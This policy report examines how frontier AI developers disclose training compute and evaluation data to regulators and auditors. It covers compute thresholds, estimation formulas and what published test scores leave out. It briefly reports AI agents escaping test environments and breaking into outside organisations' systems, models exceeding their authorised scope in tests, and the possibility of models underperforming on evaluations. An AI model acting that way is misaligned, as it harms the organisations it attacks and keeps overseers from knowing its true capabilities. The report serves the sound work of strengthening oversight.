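# Disclosure of Compute and Evaluation Data by Frontier AI Developers to Outside Reviewers

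## Who reviews frontier AI developers and what they ask to see

On 24 August 2026 the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information to companies that build general-purpose AI models, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). It asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). The Commission had to ask because hardly anyone outside the companies has this information.

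Regulators, government testing institutes, evaluators whom the companies engage, and investigators who come in after something has gone wrong all review AI developers. They want to know what a model can do and whether its developer manages the risks, and they depend on that developer for most of the evidence.

### Frontier developers, training compute and evaluations

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most laws define the term more precisely by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, so a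 developer can reach the threshold in stages. The Act covers a company as soon as it begins training such a model. A developer whose annual revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties.

People easily misread FLOP, the usual abbreviation for floating-point operation. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands the plural as operations per second, which would measure a machine's speed. The thresholds for models are total numbers of operations. A data centre running nonstop at 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach California's threshold.

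Legislators use compute as a proxy for the risks that concern them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to define the frontier by performance, counting a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, because capabilities bear more directly on risk than computing power or money does. That seems right, but performance makes an awkward legal trigger because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology, which must review these definitions every year from 2027, to aim for ones that a company can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on the first criterion but much worse on the second.

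An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers might give a model two hundred programs with security flaws and count how many it exploits, or put it to work in a simulated office and watch whether it stays within its permissions. The public usually sees only a score. Evaluation data also includes everything behind the score, including the method, the runs that testers discarded, and the transcripts, which are full logs of the inputs, outputs and actions in each run. It also includes a record of elicitation, which is the testers' effort to get the model's best performance through better prompts, better tools or more attempts. If elicitation was weak, a low score may be poor evidence of what the model can do.

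Outsiders cannot easily observe compute or evaluation data. The computation happens in data centres that the developer owns or rents, and a finished model's outputs do not show how much computation went into it. Anyone can test a released product, but Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may keep some models for internal use or offer versions with fewer safeguards only to selected customers, in which case tests on the public product miss the model that matters most. They also expect final outputs to become a poorer guide over time, because systems will combine several interacting models and a capable model may perform below its ability in a test. Published results help little, because readers can rarely work out from them the precise test conditions, whether the conclusions generalise, or whether the company softened or omitted a bad finding.

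Several of these authors work for organisations that carry out outside assessments, so they have an interest in more of them. But current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described the same gap. In an open letter of June 2024, covered by Computer Weekly in *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they wrote that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about the limits of their systems and the adequacy of their protections. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society. OpenAI replied that its staff had several channels for raising concerns, and that it also had to prevent disclosures about its technology that would help malicious actors.

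### Three audiences

What a developer discloses depends on who receives the material. Anything it publishes also reaches its competitors and people who want to misuse the model. Regulators and other authorities receive material because a law requires it, and they usually have to protect it. Contracted reviewers see what their agreements with the developer allow, and they promise to keep it confidential.

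California's Act requires different disclosures to the public and to the state. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A model used only inside the company needs no public release report, but the developer must send summaries of its risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

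The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep certain documentation for the authorities and for firms that build products on the model, and to publish a summary of the model's training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Contracted reviewers work under terms that outsiders seldom see. Brundage and colleagues describe custom contracts in which the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. They suggest that a few members of the review team read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Boards, executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and everyone else would receive a summary or a redacted version. The public would have to trust the reviewer's conclusion without seeing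 most of the evidence, so the reviewer's independence matters a great deal.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which assesses frontier models for national-security risks, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before release, CSIS reports. Although CAISI is a government body, it tests these models with the companies' consent, as a contracted reviewer would.

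### Publishing, answering and testing

Writers on AI policy use "transparency" loosely to mean publishing a document, answering a reviewer's questions, or letting the reviewer test the model.

When a company publishes information about its models, it decides what to include beyond any legal minimum and does not have to answer readers' follow-up questions. If a reviewer sends the company questions, the reviewer chooses the subject, but the company still writes the answers and selects the documents. Reviewers who test a model can at least send it inputs and record its outputs, and they may also get access to its internal workings.

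EU law gives the European Commission separate powers to request information from developers and to evaluate their models. The AI Act's *Article 91*, on the Commission's website, lets it request documents and information, while Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself. The Future of Life Institute's page on the *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) explains that a separate regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, covers the technical means of giving access to a model and the selection of independent experts. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, made the same distinction before either power took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes her as saying that answering requests and, "where necessary", giving access to models would both become mandatory in August 2026.

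A company can do any one of these things and refuse the others. California's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a developer can let a reviewer test a model without triggering the duty to publish a report on it.

Model access, company records and written answers do not make one another redundant. A reviewer could query a model for a month and still not know how many operations its training took, or what the company's own testers found and set aside. Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms whether a particular claim is true (such as a training compute figure), from evaluation, which measures something. Verifying the compute figure requires records, while measuring how well a model hacks requires access to the model. A reviewer who has only a written answer about the model's behaviour is relying on the company's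 account, which may be accurate, but has not observed the behaviour directly.

### Completeness

Completeness is how much of the material relevant to a review's question reaches the reviewer. A report can be complete without being true, or the reverse.

Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into a simulated company network. With basic tools, the model succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts. With better tools and more time, it succeeds in 40 of 100. The developer publishes only the first result, with an accurate description of the set-up. Everything in the report is true, but it omits the result most relevant to a reviewer who asks whether a determined attacker could use the model to break into a network.

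The same report might be complete for someone who asks only how the model performs with the basic tools that ordinary customers get. A document is therefore complete only in relation to a particular question, and extra pages help only if they bear on that question. Publication is a separate matter. If the developer had sent the second result to a regulator in confidence, the regulator would have complete information on this point, but the public would not.

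California forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It is debatable whether the report with 3 successes in 100 would break that rule. The EU goes further for replies to official requests. A provider risks a fine for an incomplete answer as well as an incorrect or misleading one, according to the lawyers' commentary in Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). The wording of the Commission's questions therefore matters a good deal, because a company can reply fully to a narrow request and still omit important information.

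When a developer redacts confidential material from a document, reviewers can see that something has been removed. California requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and to keep the full version for five years. A test run that nobody mentions leaves no such sign, so a reviewer can have a lot of accurate material and still be unsure whether it is complete. Brundage and colleagues grade audits partly by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest of their four levels, which they call the peak of current practice in AI, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides. Auditors could rule out material deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

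### From the 2023 order to the incidents of 2026

The United States began with a broad duty to report. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their largest models and on their large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023). The department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers, and in September 2024 it proposed a standing rule requiring quarterly reports, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every quarter on the quarter* (2024). Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). He called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome, CIO Dive reported.

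EU duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, and the power to enforce them followed a year later. California enacted a law on frontier AI developers in September 2025, New York's governor signed a similar one that December, and Illinois approved a third in 2026. CSIS finds that the heavier state proposals failed and that the laws that passed stayed close to what companies already did. In line with that pattern, California's bill gained a requirement to retain an outside evaluator in July 2025 but lost it before passage, and New York dropped a similar clause. Both states ask developers only to disclose whether they used one, while Illinois kept the requirement. The British government had repeatedly said that it would not legislate on AI for fear of stifling innovation,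 Computer Weekly noted in 2024, although it had published some early thinking on binding rules. Its AI Security Institute went on to test models before their release.

The US government partly changed its position in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House briefly considered requiring a review before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register (2026), was milder. It encourages companies to give the government 30 days of access before a public release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, and rules out any licensing requirement, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

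Then testing caused harm. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing. Boursorama reported both the attack and the disclosure in *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). Evaluation transcripts, which had mattered mostly to people who wanted to check a score, were now also evidence of what had happened on other organisations' computers. Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had received the Commission's August requests, TVN24 reported in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

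The incidents made four questions about outside review more urgent. How do reviewers obtain information, whether by law or by agreement? Why do developers withhold some of it, and when are they right to? How does a review turn into a dispute over what the reviewer may see, or may say afterwards? Which rules and practices give reviewers more of the relevant material?

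## Training compute: what is counted and how a reviewer can check it

Training compute is a single number, and legislators use it to decide which companies have any obligations to reviewers. But two honest engineers could report quite different totals for the same model, and an outsider usually cannot tell which is right.

### Where the thresholds lie

In guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission (2025) set the lower of the EU's two training-compute thresholds at 10²³ FLOP. A model that took more than that to train, and that generates language or turns text into images or video, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model under the AI Act. There are exceptions, such as a model that only transcribes speech, which does not count even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's earlier working paper had suggested a threshold of 10²² FLOP (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised it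 after deciding that the Act was not meant for the smallest models in its sample, which non-commercial groups had trained for research.

Frontier developers care about the higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above it is as capable as the most advanced models, and its provider then has extra duties to assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks. The presumption is rebuttable. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider may argue that its model is less capable than the Act presumes, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough.

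California's threshold is ten times as high, at 10²⁶, and the Act's definitions offer no comparable way to argue that a particular model should or shouldn't be covered. Some models fall between the two thresholds. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

### Which operations count

Training a model uses computation in several stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Fine-tuning then adjusts it with smaller sets of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training reinforces whatever earned a high grade. Developers also use models to write training examples, called synthetic data.

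The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That always includes the compute that directly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Compute used to generate private synthetic data also counts, even for data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10. A developer that merges existing models, or starts training from one, also counts the compute that went into them.

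Providers can leave some large uses of compute out of the total. They need not count evaluations, or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They can also omit exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments, on the reasoning that only the lessons their staff learned carried over. An abandoned pre-training run would seem to fall under the same exclusion, unless the developer resumes training from the run's saved parameters. The Commission also excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade attempts in reinforcement learning, and to generate publicly available synthetic data.

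The exclusion for distillation is the most generous. In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, called the parent. The provider need not count the compute used to train the parent, so a distilled model can have much of its parent's ability but a low compute total. The provider does apparently have to count the compute the parent uses to produce private training data for the distilled model.

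The recital that the Commission quotes on training compute lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but not reinforcement learning. The general rule still covers reinforcement learning because it changes the model's parameters. The computation used to generate the model's own attempts at the tasks seems to count too, since the attempts are private data made for training. Generating them can take more computation than learning from them.

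For models below the systemic-risk level, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Under its guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

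California gives much less detail. The text that AGORA reproduces counts both integer and floating-point operations. It includes the original run and later changes to the model in the total, but does not specify whether other work counts, such as generating synthetic data or failed runs. It also gives no estimation method or permitted margin of error.

Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 1 × 10²⁵ on having an older model generate private training data, and 4 × 10²⁵ on experiments that fail. Under the Commission's rules the total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, because the failed experiments are not counted. California's Act covers the model if generating the data counts as part of training. Otherwise the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵ and the Act does not apply.

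### Two ways to estimate the total

The Commission lets providers choose any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and it describes two. One works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average fraction of that peak the chips achieved. Utilisation is always below 100% because chips break down and have to wait for data from memory and from one another. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results.

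The other method works from the model itself. For a large language model of the standard type, the Commission gives this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute is roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the short chunks of text that the model processes in training. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working backwards from the error to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, which makes six in all. The formula holds for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time, and for those the total parameter count gives too high a figure.

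The Commission's examples show why it does not regulate by model size alone. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the lower EU threshold. A model with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above the threshold, because it trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The assumed utilisation can determine whether a model reaches the threshold of 10²³ FLOP. In another example, an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours, according to its published documentation. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50% utilisation, which gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, rounded to about 10²³. At 45% utilisation, the estimate would have been 0.97 × 10²³, just under the threshold.

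### When utilisation decides

The same problem arises with frontier models. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about that of Nvidia's H100 when it works with 16-bit numbers. Sixty days are 5.184 million seconds, so at full speed the chips would perform 5.1 × 10²⁶ operations. At 35% utilisation they perform 1.8 × 10²⁶, well over California's threshold. At 18% they perform 0.92 × 10²⁶, and the Act does not cover the model. The model reaches the threshold at a utilisation of about 19.5%. Developers seldom publish their utilisation.

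Common monitoring software reports utilisation as the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all, which can be close to 100% while the chip performs a third of the arithmetic it could. An engineer who put a busy-time figure of 95% into the formula would overstate the total, getting 4.9 × 10²⁶. The total also depends on the number format, because the Commission counts all operations equally whatever their precision, and an H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers. A reviewer who receives only a total therefore needs to ask how the developer measured utilisation and which peak speed it used.

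A reviewer can use the model-based formula as a cross-check. If the hypothetical model is dense, has 1.5 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, then 6 × P × D comes to 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. That is consistent with a utilisation of 35%, but not with a claimed 18%. The check works best for pre-training and is less reliable for reinforcement learning, where much of the computation goes into generating attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token instead of six. It also requires the parameter count and the number of tokens, which developers often keep secret.

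The EU asks for some of this. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before starting a large pre-training run. If the estimate is above 10²⁵, they have two weeks to notify the Commission. They report the figure to two significant digits and describe how they estimated it, including any approximations. They are also supposed to document their assumptions. The technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request covers computing resources and energy use. The imaginary model would be an easy case, since it passes the threshold at any utilisation above 2%.

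Training compute is harder to check for models near the EU threshold. A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP sends no notification and only has to keep monitoring its total. Given the permitted 30% margin, the true total could be 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The Commission would not see the assumptions behind the estimate unless the AI Office asked for them.

California requires even less disclosure. The Act's requirements depend on the compute total, but a developer does not have to publish that total with the other details of a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A company that believes it is below 10²⁶ operations doesn't report, and the state has to find out the total some other way.

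### What US officials would have collected

While in force, Biden's executive order gave the US government a broader claim to this information. The Commerce Department's proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) lists what the order required of companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose a serious security risk. They had to report their current and planned training, how they protected the training process, who owned and held the model's weights, and how the model had done in red-team tests. The relevant tests covered biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

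Information about clusters would have helped officials check developers' reports, since a cluster's total computing power limits how much training can happen on it. But the rule's stated purpose was to learn which models military suppliers could use, how reliable and secure those models were, and what adversaries might do with similar ones. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about industrial supplies for national defence that lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony.

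The Commerce Department sent out its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, and major developers and companies that supply them with computing power responded, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. The proposed quarterly reports would have covered the past quarter and companies' plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to confirm each quarter for seven quarters that nothing had changed.

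Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would also have had to answer the department's questions about their activities by a deadline. This may have been the most valuable part of the rule for verifying compute figures, because an official who received an implausible total could have asked for the utilisation rate behind it.

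These reporting requirements never became permanent. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024, and Trump revoked the underlying order two months later. The government seems to have collected answers under that order only once, in the 2024 survey.

### Checking the figure from outside

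Reviewers who do not want to rely on the developer's word can look for traces of the training run elsewhere.

The cloud company that rents out the chips is often the best source of evidence. It knows how many chips it supplied, of what type and for how long, so its records give every term in the hardware formula except utilisation. A reviewer can use them to calculate the most compute the run could have used. If the company supplied 15,000 chips of the imaginary type for 60 days, the run cannot have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, because even at full speed it would have needed about 19,500. If it supplied 100,000 chips for 60 days, the run could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP, but the records alone cannot establish whether it did.

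Cloud records also do not show which model the chips were training. A developer may use the same cluster for failed experiments, evaluations and customer requests, and may rent from several companies at once. If it owns its data centres, no cloud provider will have records for a reviewer to check.

A reviewer can also estimate how many chips a developer has. Few companies make advanced chips, so sales are comparatively easy to follow. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, against 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear-related goods that governments control. But a chip count shows only how much compute a developer could have used to train a model, since the developer may have spread its chips over many projects.

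Power use shows whether the chips were running. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them would need up to around 70 megawatts before cooling, which a developer can hardly hide from its electricity supplier. However, power follows utilisation only loosely, because chips also draw power while moving data. A reviewer could use meter readings to tell that a large run took place, but not to reliably distinguish 18% utilisation from 35%.

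Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, combines such clues with whatever developers publish to estimate totals for hundreds of models. Its estimates are often the only ones available, but they are uncertain. When the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The uncertain cases made up more than a third of the combined list.

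Other outside estimates differ by much more. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* claims that no current model reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. The second claim cannot be right if Belfield's figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is even roughly correct, because the threshold is only five times higher.

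For better evidence, Belfield suggests that auditors receive regular anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and later inspect the sites to check that the reports are accurate and that nobody has tampered with the chips. He also describes Shavit's 2023 proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation, which should make the scheme easier for companies to accept. In the longer term, Belfield imagines a registry in which every advanced chip has a unique identifier.

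These proposals mainly target secret training runs. They would help little in the case of the hypothetical developer, which has declared its run and disputes only the total. To settle the total, a reviewer needs the training logs and the token count. Better still, the reviewer could rerun a short stretch of the training on the same chips and measure its speed. All of this requires access inside the company, through either its cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

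Very little is public about the training compute of 2026 models. Developers of proprietary models have not published exact totals, and the numbers in circulation are estimates, according to Digital Magazin. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a reference for laboratory staff by Kodama and Chen (2026), describes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as subject to both the Californian and the European rules. This implies that each has trained, or begun to train, at least one model with 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but it doesn't show which models these are or how much more compute they used. The Commission should have more precise figures from the notifications it receives, but it must protect the confidential information in them. The public may therefore know less about a 2026 model than about Llama 3 405B, whose estimated total, by the Commission's formula, corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

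### Is compute a good trigger?

Belfield's main argument for using compute is that a developer plans its computing budget before training starts, so a regulator can know in advance that a model will need attention. People often discover a dangerous capability only after training, or even after release, he writes, and by then the model may already have done harm or been stolen.

He adds that compute is measurable, and that the expense limits frontier training to perhaps five to ten companies, which run such projects once or twice a year and can afford the paperwork. Smaller developers never come near the threshold, so they have no reporting burden. Few other measures have these advantages. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* shows that this earlier Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, required a model to have cost more than $100 million as well as passing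 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have assessed the cost themselves from average cloud prices, giving reviewers a second self-reported number to verify.

Belfield assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, and says the argument would weaken if algorithms improved a great deal or if developers could spread training over many sites. Something like the first has been happening. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier. OpenAI seems to have gained more from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger pre-training run. Reinforcement learning counts towards the total, so developers cannot escape a threshold by shifting their effort there. But a fixed threshold does not adjust for developers getting more capability from the same amount of compute.

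Training compute does not include inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model that reasons about a problem for an hour can do things it cannot do in a few seconds, though its training compute is the same. A distilled model's total also leaves out the compute used to train its parent model. The Commission concedes that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capability.

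The European threshold is also dated, since it reflects the technology of 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. A review of the threshold was nonetheless among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the threshold stays the same, it will increasingly cover models that are well behind the frontier.

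On balance, the objections to compute as a trigger are stronger when it is the only trigger than when it is the first one. The Commission can designate an efficient model that falls below the threshold and exempt a large but mediocre one above it. California's Act provides only for a yearly review of its definitions, so an unusually capable model below 10²⁶ operations stays outside the Act until legislators amend it.

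Trump's June 2026 order replaces compute with tested ability as the criterion for which models are covered. Several agencies had 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process, after which the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, would decide which systems count as covered frontier models, Washington Technology reports. This approach directly targets the abilities officials worry about, and it can cover a model that needed little compute. But the agency needs access to a trained model before it can decide, and developers can't work out beforehand whether a classified test will cover their models. A dangerous model could also escape review if testers fail to bring out its full abilities.

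## Evaluation data: what lies behind a published score

Test scores will matter as much under Trump's June order as compute totals do in California, but they are harder to check. A reviewer can compare a compute total with the number of chips or the size of the model, whereas no formula predicts how well a model should do on a hacking test.

Developers usually publish their scores in a system card (or model card), a document released with a new model that describes how they tested it. They keep most of the underlying data, from the task list to the transcripts, inside the company. Each part of that data would let a reviewer check a different claim.

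### The score and the tasks

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results from a new test, based on the Hugging Face attack, of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in 0%. A reviewer with only these two figures can check whether the company's conclusion fits its numbers, but not how reliable the 0% is, because that depends on the number of attempts. A model that oversteps one time in ten would get through 20 attempts without a lapse about 12% of the time, but would almost never get through 200.

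The task list and the method let a reviewer judge what the test measures and how hard it is. In its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, OpenAI explains that it built one set of test conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. A reader who saw only the scores would think the model misbehaved far more often than it does.

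*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) found that the answer format can matter as much as the choice of tasks. OpenAI's system card for o3, a model from April 2025, gave both o3 and its predecessor o1 a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find the mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier format had probably obscured a real improvement in a dangerous skill. This was hardly concealment, since OpenAI had named the format in its card and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

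Reviewers also need something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

A reviewer with the tasks can also look for contamination, which occurs when a developer accidentally trains a model on the test's questions, inflating its score. But even the complete task list does not show whether a score is close to the best the model can do.

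### Attempts and elicitation

Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@12 is the share it solves at least once in 12 attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt, its pass@1 is 10%, its pass@12 is 72% and its pass@30 is 96%. Pass@30 is roughly the relevant figure for an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, while pass@1 is the relevant figure if a single failure would expose the attacker.

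The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, lists what their system cards reported up to 3 June. OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's results on its hardest hacking exercises as pass@12 over 16 attempts, while Meta reported everything from pass@1 to pass@30 for Muse Spark on the hacking test Cybench. The Index describes Anthropic's Cybench method as pass@10 in one place and as pass@1 with ten trials in another. The difference matters little for Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 96% at pass@1, but it would matter a great deal for a weaker model.

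Besides attempts, prompts and tools, elicitation covers how much time the model has to think and whether it still has the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. These choices can affect the result, so a low score on a dangerous-capability test is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that breaks into a simulated network clearly has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been tested in a way that did not bring it out. A reviewer can tell which only by seeing what the testers tried. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks the developers that sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation and to match the resources of the people who might misuse the model. This standard is sensible, but a reviewer cannot tell from the score alone whether a developer met it.

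When companies describe their elicitation, reviewers can at least find the weak points. Anthropic ran its hacking tests of Opus 4.7 without the model's extended thinking mode, although it used that mode in most of its biological and chemical tests. Meta ran its most sensitive chemical and biological tests without external tools and called the results a lower bound. Google treated Gemini's low average on a set of AI research tasks as evidence that the model was unlikely to speed up AI development much. But it had left out two of the seven tasks because they need internet access, and it had barely adapted the software the model worked through. These details give reviewers specific things to test again, though they don't prove that the models are more dangerous than the companies think.

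*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests are not good enough to rule out any given harmful capability, and that most of them tend to underestimate the worst case.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions, show how much the set-up can matter. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

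ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives every company's model the same simple interface in its Standard harness, and the model decides which notes to keep as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness (approximate cost) |
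|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The harness affected Astra's performance more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra did better with reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Within the Standard harness, it did worse at low reasoning effort than with no reasoning.

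Both scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer or an attacker could get out of the model. Many people compared the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the latter came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made the same comparison in its launch coverage. ARC Prize now reports and labels both results.

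OpenAI had already found that the Standard harness held its models back. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes how staff were puzzled by Sol's low scores and looked for the cause. They had good reason to, because a high score on a famous puzzle test helps sell a model. A developer has much less reason to investigate a low score on a bioweapons test, since a higher score could delay the release or require the company to add safeguards.

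Tests of how safely a model behaves have the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covers about 60,000 scored answers from six models, each working in four set-ups. One set-up splits a job into pieces, has the model handle each separately and combines the results. It changed the measured safety rate by 7.3 percentage points.

### Every run, including the discarded ones

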